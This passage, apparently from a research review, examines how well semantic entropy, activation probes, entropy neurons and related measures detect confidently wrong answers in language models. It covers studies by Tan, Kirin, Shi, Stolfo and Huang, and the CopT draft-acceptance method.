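Semantic entropy does poorly almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for having the same meaning in every sample. Right answers sometimes vary, so semantic entropy can rank them as less certain than the errors, which explains scores below 0.5. The probe results are more informative, because the probes lost some accuracy on self-consistent errors but remained well above chance. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, scores fell to 0.69–0.79, so part of what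 the probes learned was specific to the dataset.

A probe can succeed without detecting anything about the model's own uncertainty. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on Qwen's activations reached 0.825, but a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-70B reading the same answers reached 0.874. The larger model probably knew more of the answers. A probe might also learn to recognise hard questions, which models get wrong more often.

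Kirin controlled for difficulty in a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. A probe read the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin used only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. In the first experiment, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

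Much of this advantage disappeared when Kirin took difficulty into account. On 1,164 new logic questions, token probabilities combined with simple question features, such as length and number of proof steps, reached 0.681. Activations alone reached 0.683, and all three together reached 0.734. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from adding activations ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero.

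Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. In 73 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features. The activations therefore contained information beyond difficulty, but most of it was also in the text. A simple classifier given only the words of the question and the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. The probe seems to have detected mainly that the model was about to answer too soon, since it did no better than chance when the wrong answer was not the earlier one. On grade-school maths problems, the probe chose correctly in only 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

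On shared errors, Kirin reports that the probe separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69 among the 1,855 logic answers that agreed with all the others. This estimate is uncertain because only 36 of those answers were wrong, but it is better than any measure of disagreement between those samples could achieve. The probe was still too weak to be useful in practice. Once all four answers were complete, it did not measurably improve decisions about which to accept, compared with a method that used agreement, length, token probabilities and question features.

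In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the developers of CopT, make a stronger case for activations. They consider systems in which one model passes its result to another. A model may choose a search query with 95% probability, or choose the same query with 36% when two others have 34% and 30%. The entropy is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, but the next component receives the same query. They call it confidence laundering when an uncertain decision looks dependable after such a handoff.

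In the experiment, Qwen-1.5B used web search to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. A second component then predicted whether Qwen had been uncertain. It received the answer either alone or with a numerical score, a description of the uncertainty in words, or information from Qwen's activations. It predicted best with the information from activations.

This does not show that activations are better at revealing wrong answers. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question, calculated their semantic entropy, and used it to label the question as high or low uncertainty. If all 20 answers were wrong in the same way, the correct prediction was "low uncertainty". The result for the numerical score also depends on which score the researchers passed on, because the semantic entropy would have predicted the label perfectly.

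### Confidence that changes without new evidence

A model can become more or less confident without changing its ranking of the possible answers. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, traced one way this happens. Just before the output matrix W, a step called layer normalisation divides the final activation vector x by its standard deviation σ. Leaving out some details, the token scores are:

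z = Wx / σ

An entropy neuron adds a vector v that the output matrix almost ignores, so Wv is close to zero. But v makes the activation vector larger, which raises the standard deviation to σ′. The new scores are therefore:

z′ = W(x + v) / σ′ ≈ (σ/σ′) z

When σ increases, all the scores shrink by the same factor, so the tokens stay in the same order but their probabilities become more even. For example, if "7" has a score of 4 and "9" has a score of 1, their probabilities are 95% and 5%. If σ doubles, the scores become 2 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 82% and 18%.

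To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues held individual neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average activation and measured the effect on the model's predictions. They then repeated the test with σ held fixed. Fixing σ made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons. They found similar neurons in other models of up to seven billion parameters. On repeated text, these neurons lowered the model's confidence, which limits the loss when the model wrongly predicts that the repetition will continue.

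Rescaling also changes I(S;A) when states disagree. Suppose one of two equally likely states gives "7" and "9" the scores above, and the other reverses them. I(S;A) is then 0.72 bits. Doubling σ in both states lowers I(S;A) to 0.31 bits, although each state still prefers the same token. A lower score can mean that the model has become less confident within each state, the opposite of what a user would normally infer. If the states agree completely, I(S;A) stays at zero after rescaling.

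Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to compare confident right and wrong answers in Mistral-7B, and found that the confident errors also formed late in the network. In both groups, the leading token's advantage stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and grew sharply in about the last 15%. Entropy neurons could contribute to this growth by becoming less active, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because in the confident errors the right token also fell far down the ranking, which rescaling does not change.

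Tan and colleagues' probes suggest that Huang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model's internal representations give no early warning of a confident error. The logit lens shows only which tokens an activation vector favours, while a probe can use any feature that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### What the measures were designed to do

Defenders of I(S;A) can reply that a probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction in the activations and pushing the model along it, and none consistently produced more right answers. These tests were small, but they fit the earlier finding that a belief can remain decodable where editing it no longer steers the model. If the answer does not depend on some piece of internal information, a measure of answer-relevant uncertainty should ignore it.

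This is a good reply when the aim is to explain the model's behaviour, but it matters less for catching errors, because a probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information it detects. The better objection to using a probe to catch errors is that it often adds little to what the text and repeated samples already show.

A second reply is that I(S;A) was never meant to show whether an answer is true, and the theorem behind κ is not about truth. Semantic entropy has a similar limit. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* notes that Farquhar and colleagues explicitly treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem from the one they set out to detect.

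The reply is convincing for the theorem but less so for CopT, which returns a low-scoring draft as its final answer. Shi and colleagues describe κ as an estimate of the draft's reliability, and in their error-detection experiment they also measured the share of accepted drafts that were right. That share is the relevant figure for a low score, but it depends heavily on how many of all the drafts were right. If 90% of all drafts are right, about 90% of drafts accepted at random will be right too.

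CopT can tolerate some shared errors, because its threshold only has to identify drafts that further reasoning would improve. If the model would give the same wrong answer after thousands of tokens of reasoning, accepting the draft saves those tokens without reducing accuracy. Accuracy falls when the model makes a confident error that reasoning would have corrected, and the results on recall suggest that such errors are common for facts a model contains but cannot retrieve directly. One could count these errors by making the model reason after every low-scoring draft and recording how often a wrong answer becomes right.
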